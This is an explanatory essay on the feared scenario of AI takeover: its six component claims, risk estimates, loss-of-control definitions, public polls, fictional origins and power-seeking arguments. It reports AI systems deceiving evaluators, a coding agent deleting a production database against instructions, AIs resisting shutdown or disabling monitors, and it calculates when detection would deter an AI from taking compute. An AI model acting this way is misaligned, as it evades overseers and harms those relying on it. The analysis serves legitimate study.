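# The fear that a powerful AI will rebel and take over industry and robots

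## What does the feared scenario say, step by step?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain decisive power over humanity and people cannot reverse it. The idea is older than modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised concerns about machines escaping human control. Many novels and films have since explored the idea, and pollsters now ask the public about it.

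In a familiar version, a company or government builds an extremely capable AI and connects it to enormous data centres. The AI stops taking orders and seizes more and more computers so that nobody can switch it off. It then takes over the factories and uses them to build robots under its command. Humanity ends up living under the AI's rule or dies out.

This scenario combines several predictions, and some of them could be true while others are false. Distinguishing them requires a few terms.

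### The basic terms

Compute is processing power, and AI developers need it both to train a model and to run it. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question or a camera image, into outputs, such as an answer or a movement. It learns from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote by hand. What it learns is stored in a very long list of numbers called weights, so copying the weights copies the model.

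The feared scenario is about AI agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a computer, a network or a robot. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that agents differ from earlier generative AI in an important way because they can act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. A chatbot that only answers questions can give terrible advice, but the advice does harm only if someone follows it.

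Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try actions and making those that score well more likely. The result depends heavily on how the actions are scored. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at getting them right. In another, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The score had correctly rewarded collecting the coin, but the agent had learned to go to the coin's usual location.

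Both are small cases of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The term covers everything from a missed coin to an AI takeover, so a misaligned system is not necessarily dangerous.

### Six claims

The story comes apart into six claims, and the full version needs every one of them:

1. Someone gives an AI a very large supply of compute.
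2. The AI acts against its operators.
3. It gains more compute and keeps it when people try to take it away.
4. It takes over production, meaning the factories and whatever feeds them.
5. It commands robots or some other physical force.
6. People cannot reverse the result.

The steps differ in kind, so different evidence could settle each one. Few people would dispute that AI will get the compute. OpenAI's Stargate project alone involves pledges of $500 billion over four years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Whether an AI acts against its operators depends on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when nobody asks it to. Whether it can hold on to compute, run industry and command robots depends mostly on its capability, meaning what it is able to do, and on the access that people give it. Whether anyone can reverse the result depends at least as much on people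 as on the AI. It matters how soon they notice, what they can still switch off, and whether they can agree to do it.

Evidence for one step in the scenario is not evidence for the next. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that each step toward catastrophe needs its own argument. If an AI breaks out of a test environment, that is some evidence that it might disobey, but not that it could keep a steelworks running. Likewise, a fully automated factory is not evidence that its software will disobey.

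### Rebellion without resentment

The technical argument requires only a system that pursues a goal people did not intend and is capable enough for human interference to become an obstacle. It does not require the machine to resent its masters, as the word "rebel" implies.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an AI assigned to prove a mathematical conjecture. More computing power raises its chance of success, so the best plan for that purpose is to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware. Humans, who need the Earth for other things, are in the way. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes this example and says the AI's plan comes from a powerful search for ways to meet its stated objective, without any ill will.

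Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the people cleaning it up. A planning system with the wrong objective might resist the people trying to shut it down, without hating them, because a shutdown would leave its objective unmet. An AI could also undermine human control by obeying a person who instructed it to.

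The argument does not depend on malice, so the claim that machines have no feelings does not refute it, but believing it still requires a good reason. Sienicki and Sienicki, who call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, add that a capable AI will not necessarily seek power or resist intervention, because that depends on the system and its constraints. The case for expecting such behaviour rests largely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful.

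### What six steps do to the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six claims has a 70% chance of being true, given that all the claims before it are true. The chance that the first two are both true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. For three it is 34%, and for all six it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The whole story would probably be false even though each step is more likely than not. At 90% per claim the total would be 53%, and at 50% it would be under 2%. These figures are not estimates, but they show how quickly the probability of a story falls as claims are added.

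Carlsmith did this kind of calculation to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) from power-seeking AI by 2070.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands what power is good for, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
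| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that would not seek power are much harder to build than versions that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

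In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to over 10%. Low and high guesses for the same premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, so the 5% estimate is very uncertain. The premises also don't require an AI to take over factories or robots. They could all hold if humanity lost power in some other way, so the popular story, which adds those details, cannot be more likely than the general scenario.

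Multiplication can also badly understate a risk, most easily when someone treats the claims as independent. Suppose all six claims depend on one unknown, whether AI far outstrips the people trying to contain it, and that the odds of this are even. Each claim has a 95% chance if it does and a 45% chance if it does not. Each claim then has a 70% chance overall, and a forecaster who multiplies those chances gets 12% again. The correct answer is the average of 0.95⁶ (about 74%) and 0.45⁶ (under 1%), which is 37%, about three times as much. A forecaster who had seen five of the claims come true would have learned that AI probably does far outstrip those people, and should give the last claim about a 94% chance.

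Almost any proposition can look unlikely if it is split into enough stages, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on the *multiple stage fallacy*. One example in the entry is Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, who probably made this mistake over Donald Trump's run for the Republican nomination. Even supposing that Trump had passed the first four stages, Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each of the last two. Carlsmith knew the objection, regrouped his six premises into three and still arrived at about 5%, though this is a weak check for someone already used to thinking in the original six.

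A single chain of steps leaves out other routes to the same outcome. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes them by using a branching tree, where p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the probability that AI then takes over, and p₃ the probability that its objectives do not match human ones. One path to disaster has probability p₁ × p₂ × p₃. Even if the AI's objectives do match, there is a probability p₄ that nobody can correct it, which adds a second path with probability p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄. If every value is one half, the misaligned path has a probability of 12.5% and the uncorrectable path adds 6.25%.

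*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only futures in which all or almost all humans die, and sorts them by who intends the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. The vengeful robot army of popular imagination belongs to one of these five categories, the one in which the AI itself intends to kill.

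Adding up the probabilities of separate routes can also mislead, as the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. If a danger is split into many alternatives, slightly overestimating each one can greatly inflate the total. For example, assigning 3% instead of 1% to each of ten mutually exclusive routes raises the total risk from 10% to 30%. Sienicki and Sienicki reject multiplying the same factors for every pathway, because different factors matter in each. A runaway AI needs a lot of autonomy, but people can do severe harm with an AI that has little. The six claims are more useful as a list of things to investigate than as terms in a calculation.

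### Losing control, by kind and by degree

Researchers more often speak of loss of control than of rebellion, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. A takeover is the extreme case. Sources disagree about how bad things must get before the term applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for AI that operates outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a much lower threshold, which is met when people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

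*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap with a real incident in which a coding AI wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the EU's wording, but not under the stricter wording, because regaining control was simple. Experts who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

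Misalignment is also different from loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but people might keep control of a misaligned one too if their safety measures are good enough.

In active loss of control, an AI works against oversight, for instance by hiding what it does or disabling a monitor. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the passive kind as delegation to systems whose decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. The feared scenario describes active loss of control throughout. Passive loss can happen without robots and without an AI defying anyone or seizing anything. It shares only the irreversible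 result with the feared scenario's account of what goes wrong.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further and define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Enough disruption can therefore make people lose control without any AI gaining it. The definition helps identify neglected dangers, but it is very broad. Under it, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time, and at levels of AI far below superintelligence.

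Stix and colleagues sort outcomes into three degrees by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This is the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US government risk assessment applied to cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation.

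This scheme has little evidence behind it. The team found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works. Only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate, and 4 of those ended in extinction. The team also used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so its chart cannot show an event that is severe but short.

Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study, so their scheme has no clear place for an outcome in which humanity survives under AI rule. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes a distinction that suits this case better. It separates control that is extremely costly to regain from control that is impossible to regain, and puts the complete marginalisation of humanity in the second category. By that test, an AI that permanently ruled a living, even comfortable, humanity would satisfy the last of the six claims as fully as one that had killed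 everybody.

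## How many people fear it, and where does the picture come from?

The share of people who fear an AI takeover depends heavily on how a pollster words the question. Three polls surveyed American adults in the second half of 2025. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, 69% were concerned about AI dominating humans. In a poll by Yahoo/YouGov (2025), 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), only 16% put it among the likeliest causes of human extinction. YouGov got 41% in early 2026 when it asked about technology in general, compared with 46% concerned about AI specifically in an earlier poll.

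| Poll of US adults | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 30 July to 4 August 2025, 1,509 people | "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?", with "AI dominating humans" on the list | 69% somewhat, very or extremely concerned |
| YouGov, 14 to 16 August 2025, 1,128 people | Which things are "most likely to cause human extinction", with up to three choices | 16% chose "Robots / artificial intelligence" |
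| Yahoo/YouGov, 23 to 27 October 2025, 1,770 people | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov, 18 February to 1 March 2026, 2,177 people | Concern that "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, earlier poll, 20,810 people | Concern that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |

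### Why the answers differ

Verasight's 69% combines the 28% who were somewhat concerned, the 20% who were very concerned and the 21% who were extremely concerned. Only 41% chose one of the two stronger options. The only other choices were "not at all concerned" and "I'm unfamiliar with this topic", so anyone with a faint worry had to count as concerned.

Yahoo/YouGov asked about likelihood instead of concern and set no time limit, and the published results have no "not sure" column. Each of the poll's five predictions about AI was rated likely by a majority of respondents. 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24% must have called both likely. The two predictions could both be true, but few people who had thought the matter through would hold both. Similarly, 53%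 thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. Many respondents were probably agreeing that a prediction sounded plausible, not reporting a settled forecast.

YouGov's 2026 question did not mention AI, so someone worried about nuclear weapons could also have said yes. The drop from 46% to 41% is therefore not evidence that fear of AI has faded. The 16% figure is low partly because respondents could pick only three causes of extinction, so someone who thought AI very dangerous could still have named three others. Nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%) all came ahead of robots and AI.

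The share of people giving the strongest answer varies much less. Verasight found 21% extremely concerned, and 20% told Yahoo/YouGov that the destruction of humanity was very likely. In YouGov's two polls on the end of the human race, 19% were very concerned about AI and 14% about technology. Somewhere between one in seven and one in five American adults seem to hold the fear strongly, and many more express it when a pollster brings it up.

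### Next to everyday worries

Anthropic (2026), the AI company that develops the Claude models, commissioned the largest of these surveys. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged those that personally concerned them and rated how worried they were. The share who were at least "somewhat worried" was highest for job loss (64%), followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%).

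In Anthropic's survey, 27% of respondents worried about a rogue AI destroying civilisation, the least common fear on the list, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. This is far below the 69% in Verasight's survey, although both surveys counted mild worry. Anthropic's respondents had to pick the danger out of a long list before rating it, which probably excluded many people who would have answered "somewhat concerned" to a direct question.

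Anthropic also found that respondents cited people using AI for crime, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI, but this result is unflattering to the industry.

### Has the fear grown?

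General unease about AI rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and has been steady since. In December 2022, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. That share reached 52% by August 2023 and stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026, when it was again 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

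Worry about jobs is still increasing. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) recorded a faster rise on a similar question, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared surveys taken in February to March and June to July 2026. The share of people expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States fell from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, but people can oppose data centres for many reasons besides fear of a takeover, such as electricity bills. The second survey ended on 19 July, too early to capture the public's response to most of that year's reported incidents with AI agents.

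The closest thing to trend data on rogue AI comes from the pollster Ipsos, which asks people around the world each year what they expect in the year ahead. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported that an average of 27% across 34 countries thought a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world in 2023. For 2025 the figure was 35%, unchanged from the year before, according to Ipsos' *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024), which covered 23,721 adults in 33 countries. The comparison is rough because the set of countries changed, but the figure rose and then levelled off, much as Pew's did. In the same survey, 65% expected AI to eliminate many jobs in their country, and a year later the figure was 67% in Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025).

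### Outside the United States

The fear extends beyond rich Western countries. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, GZERO Media (2026) reported in June. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". GZERO doesn't give a percentage, but these answers are useful evidence because people seem to have described the scenario in their own words. Pessimism was generally highest in rich countries. Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

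Survey results for China are mixed. In 2023, China, India and Indonesia were among the countries where significantly more people than average expected a rogue AI to cause problems. Yet in 2025, China and Indonesia showed the most excitement about AI products, and fewer than half of their respondents said such products made them nervous, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

A survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024 suggests less fear. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. The students ranked misaligned AI last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. This need not conflict with the Ipsos result, since a rogue program could cause trouble around the world without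 threatening anyone's survival. Neither survey represents China as a whole, because the students attended two elite universities and Ipsos interviewed people online.

Enthusiasm may also hide some anxiety. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, but that fear is about livelihoods, not rebellious machines. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has warned that AI must not "spiral out of control", according to The New York Times' *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026). The newspaper describes government concerns that include jobs, mental health and the Communist Party's hold on power, so losing control can mean the government losing control of society rather than an AI escaping its operators.

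The sharpest recent change was in India, where the share of people nervous about AI products rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025 while excitement rose by only 2, Stanford HAI reports. In the UK, 41% of 2,000 people surveyed in April 2026 said they were afraid of AI and 57% expected it to cause widespread unemployment, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). In Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), Australians' main worries were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse, though the campaign favours regulation and ran the survey itself.

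### The robots and factories are missing

Pollsters rarely mention robots and have gathered almost no evidence about the fear that AI will seize industry. YouGov's question about extinction combined robots and AI in one answer, so we can't tell which respondents had in mind. Ipsos (2023) asked about the threat from "AI-enabled autonomous weapons, such as drones and robots", and an average of 69% of respondents across the countries surveyed saw a threat. An army or a terrorist group could command such weapons, so the result is little evidence of how many people fear robots that obey a rebellious AI.

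None of these questions mentions an AI taking over factories. The polls measure fear of an outcome, such as domination or extinction, so they cannot show how many people believe the whole six-part story. Someone who worries about AI dominating humans may be picturing a robot army, a few powerful companies or nothing specific. Fiction is a better place to look for the detailed picture.

### How fiction assembled the story

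In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called "Darwin among the Machines". The English writer Samuel Butler, who was farming sheep there, applied Charles Darwin's new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler argued that machines were improving much faster than animals ever had, because people kept building better ones. He predicted that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

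Butler's machines gain supremacy without revolting, because people spend their lives tending them, and the machines have good reason to treat their servants well. In the letter, Butler calls for the destruction of every machine and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. The letter is an early description of passive loss of control.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which premiered in 1921, features both the revolt and the factories. It also introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial creatures made of flesh, not metal. A company mass-produces them on an island as cheap workers, and governments later use them as soldiers. After one of the company's scientists makes some of them more like humans, they rise up. Their leaders order them to kill all people, spare the factories, railways and mines, and then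 go back to work.

The play depicts a workers' revolution with machines as the workers, so its rebels feel resentment, which the technical argument for AI risk does not require. A human character has burned the only instructions for making robots, so the victorious robots own the factory but cannot use it to make more of themselves, and they begin to wear out. Later versions of the story often leave this out.

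The idea that a rebellious AI would seek more computing power appears in *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones that became the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in 1970. The United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain to prevent interference. The computer links up with its Soviet counterpart and starts giving orders under threat of nuclear attack. In the film, it demands that people clear the island of Crete and build a larger computer complex there, using the threat to force humans to do the work instead of relying on robots.

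*The Terminator* (1984) added the robot army. In the film, a military computer network called Skynet becomes intelligent, decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. Automated factories then build machines to hunt down the survivors, and humanity comes close to defeat. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet attacks because its frightened operators try to switch it off. Together, the two films contain most of the popular scenario of an AI rebellion.

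In the Chinese film *The Wandering Earth 2* (2023), humanity builds enormous engines to move the planet away from a dying sun, with help from a powerful computer called MOSS. Near the end, the audience learns that MOSS had a part in several of the earlier disasters and that it considers destroying humanity the best way to preserve human civilisation. MOSS does not hate people, and it doesn't need to seize the infrastructure because people have already installed it there. Its reasoning is closer to Minsky's example of the mathematical AI than to the anger of Čapek's robots.

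These stories mostly skip the steps that would be hardest in reality. The audience of *R.U.R.* hears about most of the worldwide uprising second-hand, and *The Terminator* covers Skynet's rise in a few lines of dialogue. Neither has to explain who supplies the factories with parts, electricity and raw materials during a war.

### Do stories and headlines cause the fear?

Some research suggests that fiction at least affects what people imagine about AI, though the resemblance between films and fears does not prove that one causes the other. Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK for *"Scary Robots"* (2019). A quarter thought that AI meant robots, while 42% could give a plausible definition. Of eight common ideas about AI's future, those about automation were the most familiar, followed by AI becoming more powerful than humans. But people could have picked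 up these associations from the news, conversation or real robots as easily as from films.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter looked at films more directly in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment on autonomous weapons. Americans who had seen more films featuring frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. The films may have made them wary, or people who already found the subject worrying or fascinating may have sought such films out. People can also oppose a weapon that an army would use without expecting machines to rebel.

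People usually choose what news they read, but experiments can get around this because the researchers decide who reads what. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people remained much more worried about the immediate harms.

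This is good evidence that coverage can change survey answers, at least for a while, but weaker evidence about people's lasting fear. Reading a few headlines just before answering questions differs from growing up with *The Terminator*, and researchers cannot easily find a comparison group that has never come across a story about rebellious machines. The participants may also have known about AI catastrophe already, in which case the headlines mostly reminded them of a fear they already had.

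Personal experience with AI may matter too. The 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm on Anthropic's list. Regular use might reassure people, but people who are relaxed about AI are also more likely to adopt it. Anthropic thinks the outlook of early adopters probably explains the difference.

Even a perfect experiment on the origins of the fear could not establish whether it is justified. Fiction and research have long influenced each other. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and cited *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler developed the argument of the 1863 letter. Turing predicted this because he thought machines would soon outstrip human abilities, and whether he was right about that does not depend on where the picture came from.

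## Why would an AI want more computing power?

Marvin Minsky gave the example of an AI that turns the Earth into computers to work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) opens with this example and cites a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig for it.

In November 2026 AI helped prove the hypothesis without seizing any resources. The newsletter *Understanding AI* reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

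The proof rules out one version of the fear, in which any machine clever enough to settle the hypothesis would first seize the world's computers. The compute that people chose to provide was evidently enough. But Minsky's machine had a single objective, too little compute to achieve it and the ability to take more. Claude is a general-purpose model that worked alongside a mathematician, and an AI that already has enough compute for its task gains nothing by taking more. The proof therefore shows that the argument's conditions can fail, even for the task Minsky chose, but it doesn't refute the argument. The size of the risk depends largely on how often those conditions would hold.

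### Different goals, same means

An AI "wants" more computing power, as the word is used here, if it can achieve its objective better by getting more.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro defined a drive as a "tendency which will be present unless specifically counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea, known as instrumental convergence, its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom wrote that some things raise the chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

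Bostrom paired the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily conclude that making paperclips is silly. Together, the two theses imply that we can predict little about a machine's final goals from its intelligence, but quite a lot about what it will find useful in pursuing them.

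Staying switched on is the simplest example of a goal that helps an AI achieve its other goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, borrows Stuart Russell's example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Any plan in which someone switches the robot off early ends without coffee, so a robot that cares only about coffee, and has no fear of death, will still rank that plan low. Similar reasoning applies to changes of goal. If someone reprograms a paperclip-making AI to minimise paperclips, the world will probably end up with fewer of them, so the AI's current goal gives it a reason to avoid the change.

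Computing power is an all-purpose resource, like money or energy, and Tarsney argues that such resources can improve an agent's prospects whatever it is trying to do. An AI also uses computing power to think, so having more may let it reason for longer or run more copies of itself.

### Three times in four

Turner and colleagues expressed the argument mathematically using Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. The researchers asked which actions would be optimal under most of the rewards an agent might have.

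Suppose an AI can let people shut it down, which leads to outcome A, or keep running, which leaves it free to choose among outcomes B, C and D. Since we don't know what the AI values, we give each outcome a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the AI does better by staying on three times in four, even though we never assumed that it values survival. If staying on left 99 outcomes open instead of three, it would be the better choice 99 times in 100.

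The theorem considers every way of shuffling a given set of rewards among states, instead of drawing rewards at random. Suppose one action leaves the agent all the options that a second action would, under different labels, and perhaps some extra ones. If the agent can't reach these options by another route, then in at least half of the shuffles the first action is at least as likely to be optimal as the second. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises "at least half" to "at least three-quarters" for avoiding shutdown in a toy environment, the same share as in the example above. It adds that in the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately would be best under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

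Turner and colleagues also give a definition of power. An agent's power in a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is roughly how well an agent could do, on average, across all the goals it might have. If each value in the example is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, outcome A is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of B, C and D is worth 0.75.

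Even under these assumptions, gaining power is not always optimal. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, moving to the more powerful position is optimal for only a third of the possible rewards, because for the others it is a detour. The results also apply only to optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and real tasks are rarely fully observable. Turner and colleagues say that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, which is the claim most relevant to computing power.

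The example also assumes that the AI loses nothing by staying on. Suppose instead that resisting shutdown takes effort or spoils something else the AI values, and that this lowers the value of staying on by 0.25. If possible values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, staying on is then best only about 50% of the time instead of 75%. With a loss of 0.5, the figure falls to about 27%.

### What a risk of getting caught does

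Taking compute also has risks for the AI. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of completing its task with the compute it has, and a 97% chance if it takes more without permission, but people have a 10% chance of noticing. Let V be the value of completing the task and P the penalty for getting caught, both measured by the AI's own objective. On average, the AI gains 0.07V and loses 0.10P by taking the compute, so doing so is worthwhile only if P is less than 0.7V.

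A penalty deters an AI only if it counts against the AI's own objective. A fine for its developer would not deter an AI that cares only about prime numbers, but the prospect of being stopped before it finishes would. If everyone who notices the theft switches the AI off at once, its chance of success is 0.90 × 0.97, or 87.3%. That is lower than the 90% it had before the theft, so even an AI with no scruples should not steal the compute.

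Small changes to the figures can reverse this result:

| Chance of success without and with the extra compute | Chance of detection | Taking it pays if the penalty is below | Chance of success if detection means shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 97% | 10% | 0.7V | 87.3%, so it does not pay |
| 90% and 97% | 1% | 7V | 96.0%, so it pays |
| 50% and 97% | 10% | 4.7V | 87.3%, so it pays |

If stealing compute would raise the AI's chance of success from 90% to 97%, the threat of shutdown deters it only if the chance of detection is above about 7%. A more capable AI could find theft more or less attractive. It might be better at hiding, which would weaken the deterrent, but it might also be more likely to succeed with the compute it already has, and so have less to gain.

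An aversion to taking things without permission could be much smaller than a penalty and still deter the AI, because the aversion applies even when nobody is watching. In the original case, any aversion worth more than 0.07V is enough. If overseers catch only one theft in ten, they need a penalty ten times that size.

Tarsney shows that if a position gives an agent more power in every direction, almost any agent that maximises its expected success will accept a small enough risk to reach it. How small the risk must be depends on what the agent wants and what it already has, neither of which can be determined from the general result.

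### Useful, but worth pursuing?

Bostrom infers what agents will probably do from what would be useful to them. Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail. To predict what an agent will do, one has to know the drawbacks, the odds of success and the alternatives as well as the benefits.

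Many goals are also bounded, meaning an agent can achieve them completely and then stop. Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery.

Defenders can reply that a bounded goal may hide an unbounded one. An AI that must settle the Riemann hypothesis can stop when it has a proof, but if it must also be as certain as possible that the proof is correct, it can always check again, and more compute would let it check faster. This is a fair point, but the gains shrink quickly. Once the AI is 99.9% certain, more compute can add at most 0.1 percentage points, so with a 10% chance of detection, a penalty of 0.01V would be enough to deter it. The reply is strongest for goals with no ceiling, such as making as many paperclips as possible, or for an AI that can take resources at almost no risk.

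Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

1. Power would help many agents to achieve their goals.
2. Many agents would pursue power.
3. Many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that an AI would disempower humanity to get more compute. Thorstad points out that money is useful for many purposes, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Even fewer want to rule the world. An AI could likewise value compute and still refuse to disempower humanity for it.

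*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* finds a gap earlier in the argument. Bostrom needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and neither account the paper examines supports a dangerous form of convergence.

### Nobody draws an AI's goals at random

The theorems and the three-in-four example assume that an AI's goals are random. This is a poor description of how developers make AI, because they train it to do particular things. Random goals represent our ignorance of what an AI's goals will be, and the results depend on what we assume we don't know.

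Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's goals are random, and still finds less convergence than Bostrom expected. Even when nobody knows what a rational agent wants, it is somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, although survival or resources may go together with having more choices later in a particular decision. The bias towards preserving desires is disputed, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

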